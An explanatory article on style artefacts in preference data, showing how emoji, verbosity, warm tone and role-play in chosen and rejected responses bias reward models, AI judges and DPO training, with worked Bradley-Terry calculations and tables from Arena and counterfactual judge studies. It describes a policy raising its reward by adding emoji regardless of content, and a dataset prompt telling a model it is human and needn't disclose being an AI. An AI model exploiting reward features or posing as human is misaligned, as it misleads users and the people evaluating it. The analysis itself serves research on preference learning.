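# Style artefacts in preference data: how emoji, verbosity and role-play in chosen and rejected responses skew reward models and preference learning

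## What are preference data, and what is a style artefact in them?

Preference data are records of comparisons between texts. Developers of language models use preference pairs: a prompt with two responses, one labelled *chosen* and the other *rejected*. They train a model on these pairs late in its development, when it already writes fluently, to move it towards answers that people find helpful and safe. They rely on comparisons partly because nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. They also do so because people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback.

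A pair might look like this one, invented for illustration:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk? | Ooh, soft yolks are the best! 🥚 Lower the egg into boiling water, give it six minutes, then pop it under the cold tap so it stops cooking. Happy dipping! 😋 | Lower the egg into boiling water and cook it for six minutes. Then cool it under running water to stop the cooking. |

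Both answers give the same instructions, but the chosen one is longer, has two emoji, and speaks as a character who likes soft yolks. The record shows which answer was chosen, but not why. As Lambert points out, the label *chosen* means only that the answer was better than the alternative shown. Both responses in a pair may be correct, or both may be wrong.

### Who does the choosing

Many labels come from paid annotators. Developers typically buy these labels from a specialist vendor and agree with the vendor on long written instructions for judging which response is better. Annotators often answer on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, which has no middle option for a tie. Developers then usually reduce the grade to "chosen" or "rejected"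 before training, so a slight preference for a cheerful tone counts as much as a strong preference for a correct answer.

Users label pairs too. Chat products sometimes show two answers side by side and ask which one the user prefers, and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website that ranks models, relies entirely on such votes. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) works through a complication that arises because these voters usually write their own prompts. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, they get answers full of jargon, and they like jargon more than other people do. The votes on technical answers therefore come disproportionately from people who like such answers, and a model trained on these votes may wrongly generalise that group's taste to everyone.

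The cheapest labeller is an AI judge, a language model that a developer asks which of two responses is better. The developer can also have the judge score several responses one at a time, and then pair the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. According to Lambert, it is not public how much of the data behind today's leading models comes from people and how much from AI judges.

Some preference pairs are labelled without a judge. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture by Lambert that accompanies the textbook, gives the example of a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase. The developer runs the prompt once with the lowercase requirement and once without it, and marks the first output as chosen. A few lines of code can check that the chosen output is all lowercase. The label costs nothing and reflects how the developer made the pair.

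### What the labels train

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard sequence. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses of good quality. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, which is the name for the language model that is being trained to produce responses. Next comes a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. It learns its scores from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

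P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here P is the probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response to the rejected one, and r_chosen and r_rejected are the scores of the two responses to the same prompt. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

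The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Anything that adds the same amount to both cancels out, so the pairs determine how far apart two answers to a prompt score, but not the absolute score of either. Each score is also a single number that has to reflect everything that might sway a labeller. Lambert's lecture lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among these influences, along with the labeller's own culture and the design of the voting page.

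The policy then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Without a constraint, this training can lead the policy to write kinds of text that the reward model no longer scores accurately, so developers subtract a KL penalty from the scores. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A smaller β lets the policy move further.

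Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the policy itself to score each response as β × ln(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the policy gives to the response and p₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to it. A response scores high if training has made it more likely. DPO puts these scores into the same Bradley-Terry formula, so fitting the labels means raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

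Basic DPO is offline, meaning the pairs are fixed before training starts. In online training, the current policy generates new responses, a reward model or another judge labels them, the policy learns from the result, and the cycle repeats. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compare the two in *From Lists to Emojis*, their study of formatting habits.

### When presentation predicts the label

A style artefact is a feature of presentation that predicts the chosen label in a dataset, although the people who collected the labels meant them to record something else. Emoji, length, bold type, a warm tone and speaking as a character can all be style artefacts. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of the reward, which acts like a sum of scores for separate concepts, including some that correlate with the labels but that nobody intended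 to reward.

Whether a feature is an artefact depends on what the dataset is meant to teach, so the same feature can be an artefact in one dataset and intended in another. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) wanted models to talk more like people, so they built pairs in which the chosen answer is casual and the rejected one formal. The casual tone is intended there, but it becomes an artefact if somebody mixes the pairs into a general collection meant to teach helpfulness. Emoji are a less clear case, because the instruction for the chosen answers permitted them ("Emojis? Totally cool") without asking for them.

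A style can predict the label because it caused the vote. For example, a reader who finds the same facts in both egg answers might pick the cheerful one because it is cheerful. Researchers can test for this with counterfactual pairs, which are two responses that differ in only one feature. Zhang and colleagues made 200 such pairs for each of several features by removing the feature from responses that had it. A judge indifferent to the feature should pick the version that has it about half the time.

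Developers may not want to train a style into a model even if it wins votes. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature spurious if it should not determine how the model behaves, whether or not it can influence annotators. The paper's mathematics is slightly narrower than this definition, because it assumes that preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change. That assumption fails for a reader who preferred a response because of its emoji.

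In other cases, the style only accompanied better content. One of Lambert's slides compares "Paris." with a longer answer that adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The longer answer wins, but we can't tell from the vote alone whether it won because of its length or its extra information. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang raise the same problem with their own analysis of user votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. On a reasoning question, writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a follow-up that adds emoji and emotional tone to the analysis, acknowledges that a positive tone may also go with good answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that if two features always occur together, no analysis of those data can separate their effects.

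A style difference can also come only from how somebody built the pair. In Çalık and Akkus's dataset, one model answered every question twice, first under an instruction to chat like a friend and then under an instruction to be formal and professional. The friendly answer was always the chosen one. Nobody compared the two answers, so the label is not evidence of which one readers prefer or which is more accurate. These pairs have the same format as pairs labelled by a careful annotator, so the format doesn't show how the label was assigned.

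### One weight, three histories

Take 1,000 pairs in which exactly one response contains emoji, and suppose that this response is the chosen one in 700 of them. Now fit the simplest possible reward model, one that notices nothing but emoji. It gives a response the score *w* if there are emoji in it and 0 if there are none. In each of these pairs the emoji response leads by *w*, so the model predicts that it wins with probability σ(*w*). The fit is best when the prediction matches the observed rate:

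σ(*w*) = 0.7, and therefore *w* = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

Pairs in which both responses have emoji, or neither does, don't affect *w*, because the gap in score is zero whatever the value of *w*. The calculation follows a general rule from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, that the difference between two scores is the inverse logistic function of the probability that the first response beats the second. A rate of 50% would give a weight of 0, and a rate of 90% would give 2.20. At 100%, no value is best, because every increase in the weight improves the fit. A model whose only feature was casual tone would have a rate of 100% on Çalık and Akkus's pairs, so its weight would grow until training stopped.

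The 700 wins could have come about in very different ways that all give the same weight of 0.85. The content may have been equally good in every pair, with readers picking the emoji response seven times in ten. Or readers may have ignored the emoji and picked the better content nine times in ten, and the emoji response happened to have the better content in 750 of the pairs. It then won 675 of those and 25 of the other 250, which makes 700. Or there may have been no readers, only a script that marked the output of a "friendly" instruction as chosen, and the emoji were in the friendly answer 700 times and in the other answer 300 times.

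More pairs from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the number. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in general terms. A style can gain weight because it differs on average between chosen and rejected responses, or because it correlates with differences in content that predict which response is chosen. Both are properties of the source, so a larger sample doesn't remove them.

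A researcher could tell the histories apart by deleting the emoji from all 1,000 pairs and asking readers to vote again. If emoji caused the original votes, the responses that used to have emoji should now win about 500 pairs instead of 700. If content caused the votes, those responses should still win about 700. No one has voted on the scripted pairs before, so their result could go either way.

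A reward model that also measured content would partly separate its effect from that of emoji, without any new votes. If content alone decided the votes, a model that measured it perfectly would give better content a weight of 2.20 and emoji a weight of zero. Real reward models measure content imperfectly and detect emoji easily, so they can still give emoji some of that weight.

The difference starts to matter when a policy is trained to maximize the score. The policy can easily add an emoji to an answer, which raises this reward model's score by 0.85 points whatever the answer contains. The reward model in effect predicts that readers will prefer the answer with the emoji to an otherwise identical one 70% of the time. That would be right for readers who enjoy emoji, but readers who had been choosing better content all along would split evenly between the two.

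## How do emoji and role-play get into chosen and rejected responses?

Most of the style in preference pairs comes from how developers produce the two responses. They can give a model different instructions for each response, edit one response afterwards, have a model play a character in both, or reuse answers from older models. In many datasets, the step that creates the style also determines which response is labelled chosen and which rejected.

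### One model under two instructions

Çalık and Akkus published their pairs of friendly and formal answers as the Human-Like-DPO-Dataset, which has 10,884 pairs on 256 topics. Meta's open model Llama 3 405B generated the questions, and the smaller Llama 3 70B generated the answers. Some questions are small talk about experiences and preferences, while others cover subjects such as universal basic income.

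The friendly instruction, which produced the chosen answers, encourages personal stories, jokes, opinions and sympathy. It also tells the model that it is a human and needn't mention being an AI. The formal instruction calls for precise language without personal opinions or emotional expressions.

Çalık and Akkus print excerpts from five pairs. Together with the two instructions, these show how much changes between the sides at once:

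| What differs | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | The instruction permits them | The instruction doesn't mention them |
| Register | "Quantum entanglement, man" | A textbook definition of entanglement |
| Opening | "I totally get it!" | "Good day" |
| Personal experience | The speaker has struggled with meditation, or had good advice from a grandmother | The speaker has no personal experiences or emotions |
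| Being an AI | One of the five excerpts mentions it | Two of the five excerpts mention it |
| Opinions | The instruction encourages them | The instruction rules them out |
| Questions back to the user | The instruction encourages them | The instruction doesn't mention them |

Some of these differences come from the wording of the instructions. The formal instruction includes a sample greeting that starts with "Good day", and two of the five rejected excerpts start the same way. If that proportion held across the dataset, a model could recognise two in five rejected answers from their first two words.

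The admissions of being an AI come from the models' default behaviour. Çalık and Akkus note that the standard versions of such models tend to add disclaimers of this kind. The formal instruction doesn't ask for them but, unlike the friendly instruction, didn't suppress them either.

Chosen and rejected responses do not divide perfectly by style. In one pair, the question is about the best part of a daily routine, and the speaker in the chosen answer admits to being "just a chatbot". The rejected answer explains why a language model doesn't watch films or shows, which seems to answer a different question, so the two answers differ in relevance as well as style.

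None of the printed excerpts contains an emoji. However, when Çalık and Akkus later asked people to compare their trained models with the originals, they first removed all emoji from the answers so that voters couldn't use them to identify a model. This suggests that the trained models used emoji often enough to be identifiable.

A developer who wants only a warmer tone therefore also gets responses that describe invented childhoods. Changing one line of the instruction at a time would have produced pairs much closer to counterfactual pairs, although the model would still have reworded the rest of the answer.

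### Emoji as the goal, and emoji on both sides

Some developers deliberately train models to use emoji. Orion-zhen's *Emoji datasets*, whose motto is "All for emoji!", consists of four small collections of pairs for DPO. They are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and range from 899 to about 1,560 pairs. Three cover physical reasoning, mathematics and code, and the fourth is named after Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for absurd trick questions.

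A user named Tramac asked on the fourth dataset's page how its maker had generated the emoji in the chosen answers (*请问chosen中的emoji是如何生成的呢?*), but the question has no reply. The method matters because asking a model for a new answer with emoji can change everything else in the answer too, whereas adding emoji to a finished answer doesn't change its content.

Each row of shareAI's DPO-zh-en-emoji dataset has a question in Chinese, an answer in Chinese and an answer in English, and both answers are full of emoji. The answer columns are named after their languages, so whoever loads the data decides which answer is chosen and which is rejected. ModelScope's *Best Practices for ORPO Algorithm*, a guide to a training framework called SWIFT, uses the dataset to make Llama 3 8B respond in Chinese, so SWIFT treats the Chinese answer as chosen and the English one as rejected.

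The guide's sample question asks what a complete project management process includes. The Chinese answer opens with a laugh about how common the question is, then lists six stages. The English answer is written in the voice of a wizard, addresses the reader as "fellow wizarding friend" and "thee", and lists fourteen steps. The Chinese answer has 19 emoji, counting its boxed numerals, and the English one has 17. The two answers therefore differ little in emoji count, but they do differ in language, length and role-play. If role-play were more common in the English answers across the dataset, it would predict the rejected label even though nobody meant to discourage it.

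ModelScope's guide uses ORPO, a method related to DPO that combines SFT on the chosen answers with a penalty on the rejected ones. The SFT part trains the model to imitate the whole chosen Chinese answer, including its emoji, whether or not the English answer has them.

### Characters on both sides

Datasets for role-play usually put the character in the prompt. One collection of about 12,700 pairs on Hugging Face starts each conversation with a persona card, a short description of the character the model should play. One card introduces Emma, a shy nerd who likes comic books and whiskey. When the user says hello, she smiles nervously and fiddles with her glasses. The chosen and rejected sides start with the same card and conversation, so both replies are supposed to be in character. The label must therefore reflect something other than the presence of a character, but the collection has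 no documentation explaining what. Some cards are also repeated. Emma's card and one for a project manager called Isabella each appear twice in the first 25 rows.

The label is much clearer in *ArcANE* (2026), a study of whether role-playing models stay in character at the right point in a story. Its 14,671 pairs cover 55 characters from 12 novels. Both answers in a pair respond to the same scenario and question as the same character, but at neighbouring stages of that character's development. If the character grows from timid to brave, one answer might be timid and the other braver. The chosen answer is the one that fits the stage in question, so no rater compares the two.

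Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, instead used human rankings of five replies to the same conversation to train a reward model for role-play. Annotators were asked to favour natural, vivid replies that were faithful to the character, and to mark down emotional flatness. Vividness is therefore part of what the label should record here, not a style artefact.

Ding and colleagues also had to deal with an unwanted style difference in their test set. They took existing role-play dialogues, some of them from novels, and had the model DeepSeek-V3.1 write competing replies where there were none. A novelist's line and a model's line are likely to differ in style whatever their quality, so the team also had DeepSeek rephrase the original replies, which makes the two styles more similar.

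Other developers widen the gap, for example by withholding the character's description from the model that writes the rejected answer. *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) contains a prompt that lists the descriptions of both the user and the character as "unknown". The resulting answers can follow the conversation but can't draw on a description of the character.

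Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, edited the rejected replies instead. They first trained a reward model on several thousand pairs that experts had labelled, and then used it to look for more training pairs in unlabelled data. When it couldn't confidently rank a pair, they made the rejected reply worse. Their example is a conversation between Doraemon, a robot cat from a Japanese comic, and the schoolboy Nobita, who wants help with an exam. In the original pair, both replies are in character and both include a stage direction. Doraemon rummages in his gadget pouch in the chosen reply and stomps angrily in the rejected one. The team shows three ways to degrade the rejected reply:

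- Delete the stomping and keep the words, so that only the chosen reply has a stage direction.
- Cut the reply to "I'm not helping you this time", which also makes it much shorter than the chosen one.
- Replace it with a reply from a different character, Shizuka.

The first two edits create surface differences that a reward model can detect without understanding the character. Any preference it learns for stage directions or length could then spread to new data. Fang and colleagues used a reward model trained with their method to score replies for RoleplayPref, a dataset of 16,888 dialogues in which six language models play 1,108 characters.

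### Florid answers as the rejected side

Some datasets are meant to remove a style. In humanizer-dpo, which an AI agent called ML Intern generated, the chosen answers are plain and the rejected ones have habits people associate with AI writing. One prompt asks for a product launch timeline. The rejected answer gives it as three lines, each with an emoji (a rocket, a light bulb or a tick) followed by a bold label. The chosen answer gives nearly the same information in ordinary sentences. Another pair differs only in whether the quotation marks are straight or curly.

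In many other pairs, the content differs too. The rejected summary of *Romeo and Juliet* praises the play as a testament to the power of love, while the chosen one explains how a letter fails to reach Romeo. A reader could prefer the chosen summary for its information alone.

The plain answer is sometimes no better than the rejected one, because some pairs come from templates that don't fit their subjects. In one pair, the prompt is a request for a short explanation of Porto, the Portuguese city. The chosen answer describes how much companies saved by "using Porto, Portugal", and gives a percentage and a named consulting firm. The rejected answer refers vaguely to experts and industry reports. Both are nonsense, but the chosen one adds an invented statistic. These pairs reward precise-sounding numbers as well as plain prose.

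### How old answers reach new datasets

A model's habits can outlast the model, because developers build new datasets out of old ones. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trace some of these connections in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection, contains answers from 17 language models, including GPT-4, which also scored the answers. TuluDPO, a mixture of 272,898 pairs, draws partly on UltraFeedback. Djuhera and colleagues made a new mixture, UltraMix, by selecting pairs from these two datasets and three others. An answer that GPT-4 wrote for UltraFeedback can therefore end up in training data two mixtures later, along with any emoji, bold headings or stock phrases it contained.

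Developers know about the problem. According to the documentation of Oumi, a platform for training models, orpo-dpo-mix-40k combines earlier preference datasets, including a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. Its makers used rules to filter "gptisms", or phrases typical of GPT models, out of the chosen answers. Such rules can catch known phrases but are less suited to catching a general tone.

Selecting pairs can also reinforce a style. To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues mostly kept pairs in which an existing reward model, FsfairX, scored the chosen answer above the rejected one, and set a minimum score for the chosen answers. If FsfairX scores a style highly regardless of answer quality, chosen answers with that style are more likely to pass the filter.

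### How often the labels hold up

Djuhera and colleagues also used FsfairX to check the labels in the five datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and TuluDPO, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement probably comes from pairs with almost identical answers. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 sometimes gave both answers the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary. Arbitrary labels don't favour any style, but if a judge settles near-ties by picking the livelier answer, liveliness will predict the label.

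Agreement was better in the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, but it has its own style difference. The chosen programs work and include explanatory comments, while the rejected ones contain deliberately planted, unmarked bugs. In some pairs, the two programs do the same thing and only the chosen one has the extra comments.

When FsfairX disagrees with a label, the label may still be right, because FsfairX also learned from preference data and could have picked up style artefacts there. A second reward model gave broadly similar results, but it might share the same biases. Training on another dataset, HelpSteer3, gave better evidence that some of the labels are wrong. Dropping the pairs whose labels FsfairX contradicted raised average benchmark scores by 0.72 points for a Llama model and 0.37 for a Qwen model. Keeping only the pairs with large score gaps lowered the scores by 1.08 and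 0.67 points. The study did not label emoji, tone or role-play within the answers, so it doesn't show how many of the doubtful labels are due to style.

### Three layouts

A style feature can appear in the chosen response, the rejected response or both, and this can vary by feature within one dataset. For example, after Fang and colleagues delete the stomping, both replies still have Doraemon's voice, but only the chosen one has a stage direction. How each arrangement affects a reward model depends partly on what else differs between the two responses.

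| Where the style is | How it gets there | Examples | What else can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in chosen | A developer asks for the style on one side, or deletes it from the other | Casual tone in Human-Like-DPO-Dataset; stage directions in some pairs that Fang and colleagues edited | Invented experiences, admissions of being an AI, relevance |
| Only in rejected | A developer uses the style as an example of what to avoid | Florid prose and decorative emoji in humanizer-dpo | Amount of information, invented statistics |
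| In both | The same character description applies to both answers, or both answers use the style for another reason | Characters in the persona-card pairs and in *ArcANE*; emoji in DPO-zh-en-emoji | Stage of the character's story, language, length |

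## Do people and AI judges prefer emoji, length and warmth?

People who compare two answers tend to choose the longer and more heavily formatted one. Whether they prefer the warmer one depends on where researchers collect the votes. Emoji have hardly any measurable effect on their votes overall. AI judges differ much more from one another. Some almost always choose the version with emoji, and others usually reject it.

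### Counting emoji in preferred answers

Zhang and colleagues counted style features in four collections of pairs and compared the preferred responses with the others. Their figures for emoji and length are:

| Dataset | Labeller | Pairs | Emoji in preferred | Emoji in unpreferred | Words in preferred | Words in unpreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 49,865 | 0.73% | 0.62% | 192 | 160 |
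| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 169,927 | 1.99% | 1.40% | 325 | 239 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,135 | 1.08% | 1.00% | 198 | 175 |
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixture | 700,000 | 0.49% | 0.61% | 167 | 140 |

Preferred responses are longer in all four datasets. Emoji are rare in all four, and their frequency differs little between preferred and rejected responses. Both Arena's voters and GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback, slightly favoured responses with emoji, and the relative difference is larger in Arena. Zhang and colleagues' counts therefore don't clearly support their conclusion that GPT-4 prefers emoji and people do not.

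The percentages also limit how often responses with emoji could have beaten responses without them. In Arena's data, about 364 preferred responses and 309 unpreferred ones have emoji. If no pair has emoji in both responses, the emoji response won 364 of 673 comparisons, or 54%. Any pair with emoji in both adds one to each count without showing a preference, so excluding such pairs would raise the rate. The same calculation gives at least 59% for AlpacaEval and 52% for UltraFeedback, and at most 45% for the RLHFlow mixture.

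These rates don't isolate the effect of emoji, because the two responses in a pair differ in other ways. In AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4 wrote one response in every pair and one of 258 other models wrote the other. Any habit that the better models share will look like something the judge prefers.

What the judge is asked to rate may also affect how much it favours formatting. GPT-4 gave one overall preference for AlpacaEval, but for UltraFeedback it scored each response separately on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average decided the label. Bold type appears in 43% of preferred and 17% of unpreferred responses in AlpacaEval, compared with 3.2% and 2.6% in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that formatting has less influence when the judge scores specific qualities.

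### The same answer with and without emoji

Counterfactual pairs get around the problem of mixed differences. Zhang and colleagues made their 200 pairs per feature from answers that seven small open models gave to Arena prompts, and asked seven judges to compare the two versions. A tie counted as half a win. The table shows how often the version with the feature won:

| Judge | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Affirmative phrasing | Bold | Lists |
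|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | 97.25% | 77.75% | 85% | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.75% | 80.5% | 88.75% | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| Pairwise-model | 70.5% | 64.25% | 47.75% | 97% | 93.5% |
| ArmoRM | 55% | 34.5% | 28.5% | 98% | 50.5% |
| OffsetBias | 28% | 38% | 30.5% | 77.5% | 84% |
| Zephyr | 26.5% | 72% | 21% | 37.5% | 50% |
| FsfairX | 15% | 28.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 68.5% |

Six of the seven judges favour bold type, but they split on emoji. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic, a model that writes out its verdicts, favour every feature in the table. FsfairX, the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used to check labels and select pairs, rejects the emoji version 85% of the time. So their filter may have made emoji less common in chosen answers.

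Zhang and colleagues list emoji among the features for which FsfairX shows no bias. They seem to mean no bias in favour, since 15% is far below an even split. FsfairX was trained on the RLHFlow mixture, where emoji were slightly more common in unpreferred responses, so its bias against emoji matches the direction of its training data. Zephyr chose the emoji version only 26.5% of the time, even though it was trained on UltraFeedback, where emoji were slightly more common in preferred responses.

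OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained on data meant to reduce several biases, but not those about formatting. It penalises emoji less than FsfairX does and favours bold type less, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

A win rate in this test measures how consistently a judge prefers a feature, not how strongly. A reward model that added a thousandth of a point for emoji would choose the emoji version every time if the two responses were otherwise equal, but that bonus would almost never outweigh a difference in content. Skywork-Critic's 97.25% win rate therefore doesn't show that emoji could make it choose a worse answer. Zhang and colleagues do report separate cases in which GPT-4 chose the response with worse content because it had better formatting, such as bold type.

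Only models took the counterfactual test. For people, the evidence comes from votes on ordinary pairs, and researchers have to separate the features statistically.

### Arena's regression

Arena's operators do this with a regression, a formula that they fit to all the votes at once. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a competing leaderboard, writes out a regression of the same kind. In simplified notation:

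P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for style. β_A and β_B are the overall strengths of the two language models that wrote the responses. Each x is the difference between the two responses in one style feature, such as the number of emoji, and each γ is that feature's coefficient. A positive coefficient means that the response with more of the feature wins more often than the strengths of the two models would predict.

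In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the post that introduced Arena's sentiment control, added emoji count and tone to the features. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and put the chatbot's tone into one of five classes. The researchers fitted the regression once with all the features and once without length and formatting:

| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
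|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. If two equally strong models give responses that differ only by one unit of length, the longer response wins with probability σ(0.2381), or 56%. One extra unit of emoji lowers the probability from 50% to 49.9%. In Arena's earlier style analysis, a unit was one standard deviation of the difference between responses, so these are the effects of fairly ordinary differences.

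The emoji coefficient answers a narrow question. Suppose two responses have the same length, formatting and tone, and come from equally strong models. Does the one with more emoji win more often? On average, it does not. But that leaves several ways for emoji to affect votes:

- Emoji may work through tone. If a smiley turns a "positive" reply into a "very positive" one and readers vote for the cheerfulness, the regression credits the gain to tone. The second column doesn't settle this, because it still includes tone. A regression with emoji count and no tone would come closer to the total effect.
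- Opposite tastes may cancel out. Some readers may like emoji and others dislike them, or the same reader may like them in a birthday message and dislike them in a legal question.
- The effect may not follow a straight line. One emoji could help and fifteen could hurt, which might average out to a slope near zero.
- A model's habits may count towards its strength. If a model put five emoji in every reply, its emoji would be inseparable from everything else about it, and their effect would end up in β.

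### Warm, neutral and rude replies

Chen and colleagues also calculated how often each tone beats each other tone. Each cell shows how often the tone in the row won:

| | vs very negative | vs negative | vs neutral | vs positive | vs very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
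| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Very positive replies beat every other kind, and neutral replies lose to everything except mildly negative ones. Surprisingly, very negative replies, which are angry, sarcastic or harshly critical, beat both neutral and mildly negative ones. Chen and colleagues think this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where users ask for an insult and vote for the chatbot that delivers one. If so, these votes don't show a general liking for rudeness.

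The effects look much larger in the win rates than in the regression coefficients. A very positive reply beats a neutral one 64% of the time, a gap of 0.56 in log-odds, but the two tones' coefficients in the full regression differ by only 0.054. The exact conversion depends on how the researchers scaled the features, but most of the advantage seems to disappear once the regression controls for length, formatting and model strength. Very positive replies may often be long, or come from models that people prefer for other reasons.

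Length has a similarly large effect in raw votes from a different product with different voters. Scale AI collected votes inside a chat application, where users occasionally saw a second model's reply next to the one from the model they were using. A response 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. The two rates don't add up to 100% because users could also call a tie. Users also favoured richer formatting.

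### Three groups of human voters

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for 40 traits in three datasets of human votes. They used 10,000 English Arena conversations from the summer of 2024; MultiPref, which has 10,000 comparisons with votes from both experts and non-experts; and PRISM, which has around 8,000 conversations, mostly about controversial topics and values. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled which response in each pair showed a trait more, or marked the trait as not relevant, and the researchers compared these labels with the human votes.

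Their main measure, strength, multiplies two numbers. Relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows the trait more than the other. The second number, Cohen's kappa, is agreement beyond chance. It is 0 if people choose the response with the trait half the time, 1 if they always choose it and −1 if they never do. For emoji, the strength rounds to 0.00 in all three datasets, but this is mostly because emoji are relevant in only 1–2% of pairs. Converting kappa back into a percentage shows what people chose in the pairs where a trait was relevant:

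| Trait | Pairs where relevant | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 94–96% | 68% | 58% | 64% |
| More structured formatting | 20–71% | 75% | 62% | 73% |
| Friendlier tone | 30–41% | 71% | 53% | 62% |
| More enthusiastic tone | 16–19% | 73% | 59% | 56% |
| More casual language | 7–17% | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| More emoji | 1–2% | 55% | 54% | 39% |

The Arena figure for emoji, 54%, matches the lower limit from Zhang and colleagues' counts. It comes from only about 200 pairs, and the PRISM figure from fewer than about 100, so neither is precise. But PRISM's voters also voted against casual language, which appears in many more pairs. A relaxed tone may suit a request for a joke better than a question about abortion or religion.

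In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs as the human annotators, so their preferences can be compared directly. Both the people and the AI judge favoured verbose responses. The strength was 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert votes, 0.37 in both samples of non-expert votes, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Structured formatting and bold type also had their highest strength in GPT-4 Turbo's labels. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI judge, and to some extent the non-experts, may follow simpler rules of thumb than the experts.

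These are correlations, as in Arena's regression. In the Arena sample, responses that Gemini marked as more factually correct also tended to be longer and more structured. Gemini might have marked some responses as more correct because they were more polished. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with Gemini's choices on factual correctness only 64% of the time, compared with 95% for verbosity.

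### Looking for preferences without a checklist

A fixed list of traits leaves out any that its makers didn't think of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder to find the differences between responses. This tool breaks a complicated numerical representation into a small number of separately readable features. They turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one response's numbers from the other's, and trained the autoencoder on the results. It described each pair with about four active features out of 32. They then used a language model to put each feature into words and a regression to estimate how each feature affected the vote with length held fixed.

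They applied this to seven datasets after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. Formatted responses won more often in most of the datasets. On Arena, a response with headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 percentage points higher than its counterpart. On Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values and everyday choices, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowered the win rate by 48 points. Length was held fixed, so these differences don't arise simply because formatted answers are longer.

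Preferences about tone differed between datasets. Movva and colleagues defined one feature as an informal, expressive tone with jokes, exclamations or emoji, and used a language model to look for it across datasets. Arena's voters strongly preferred this tone, but in PRISM it was the most disliked of the features compared. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of votes on helpful and harmless replies. A developer who mixes these datasets would train on contradictory votes about tone.

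PRISM's annotators preferred responses that didn't mention being an AI, by 8 points. On Arena, responses that avoided sexual or intimate role-play lost 14 points. So some votes for a model that stays in character are votes for content that many developers would rather not train models to produce.

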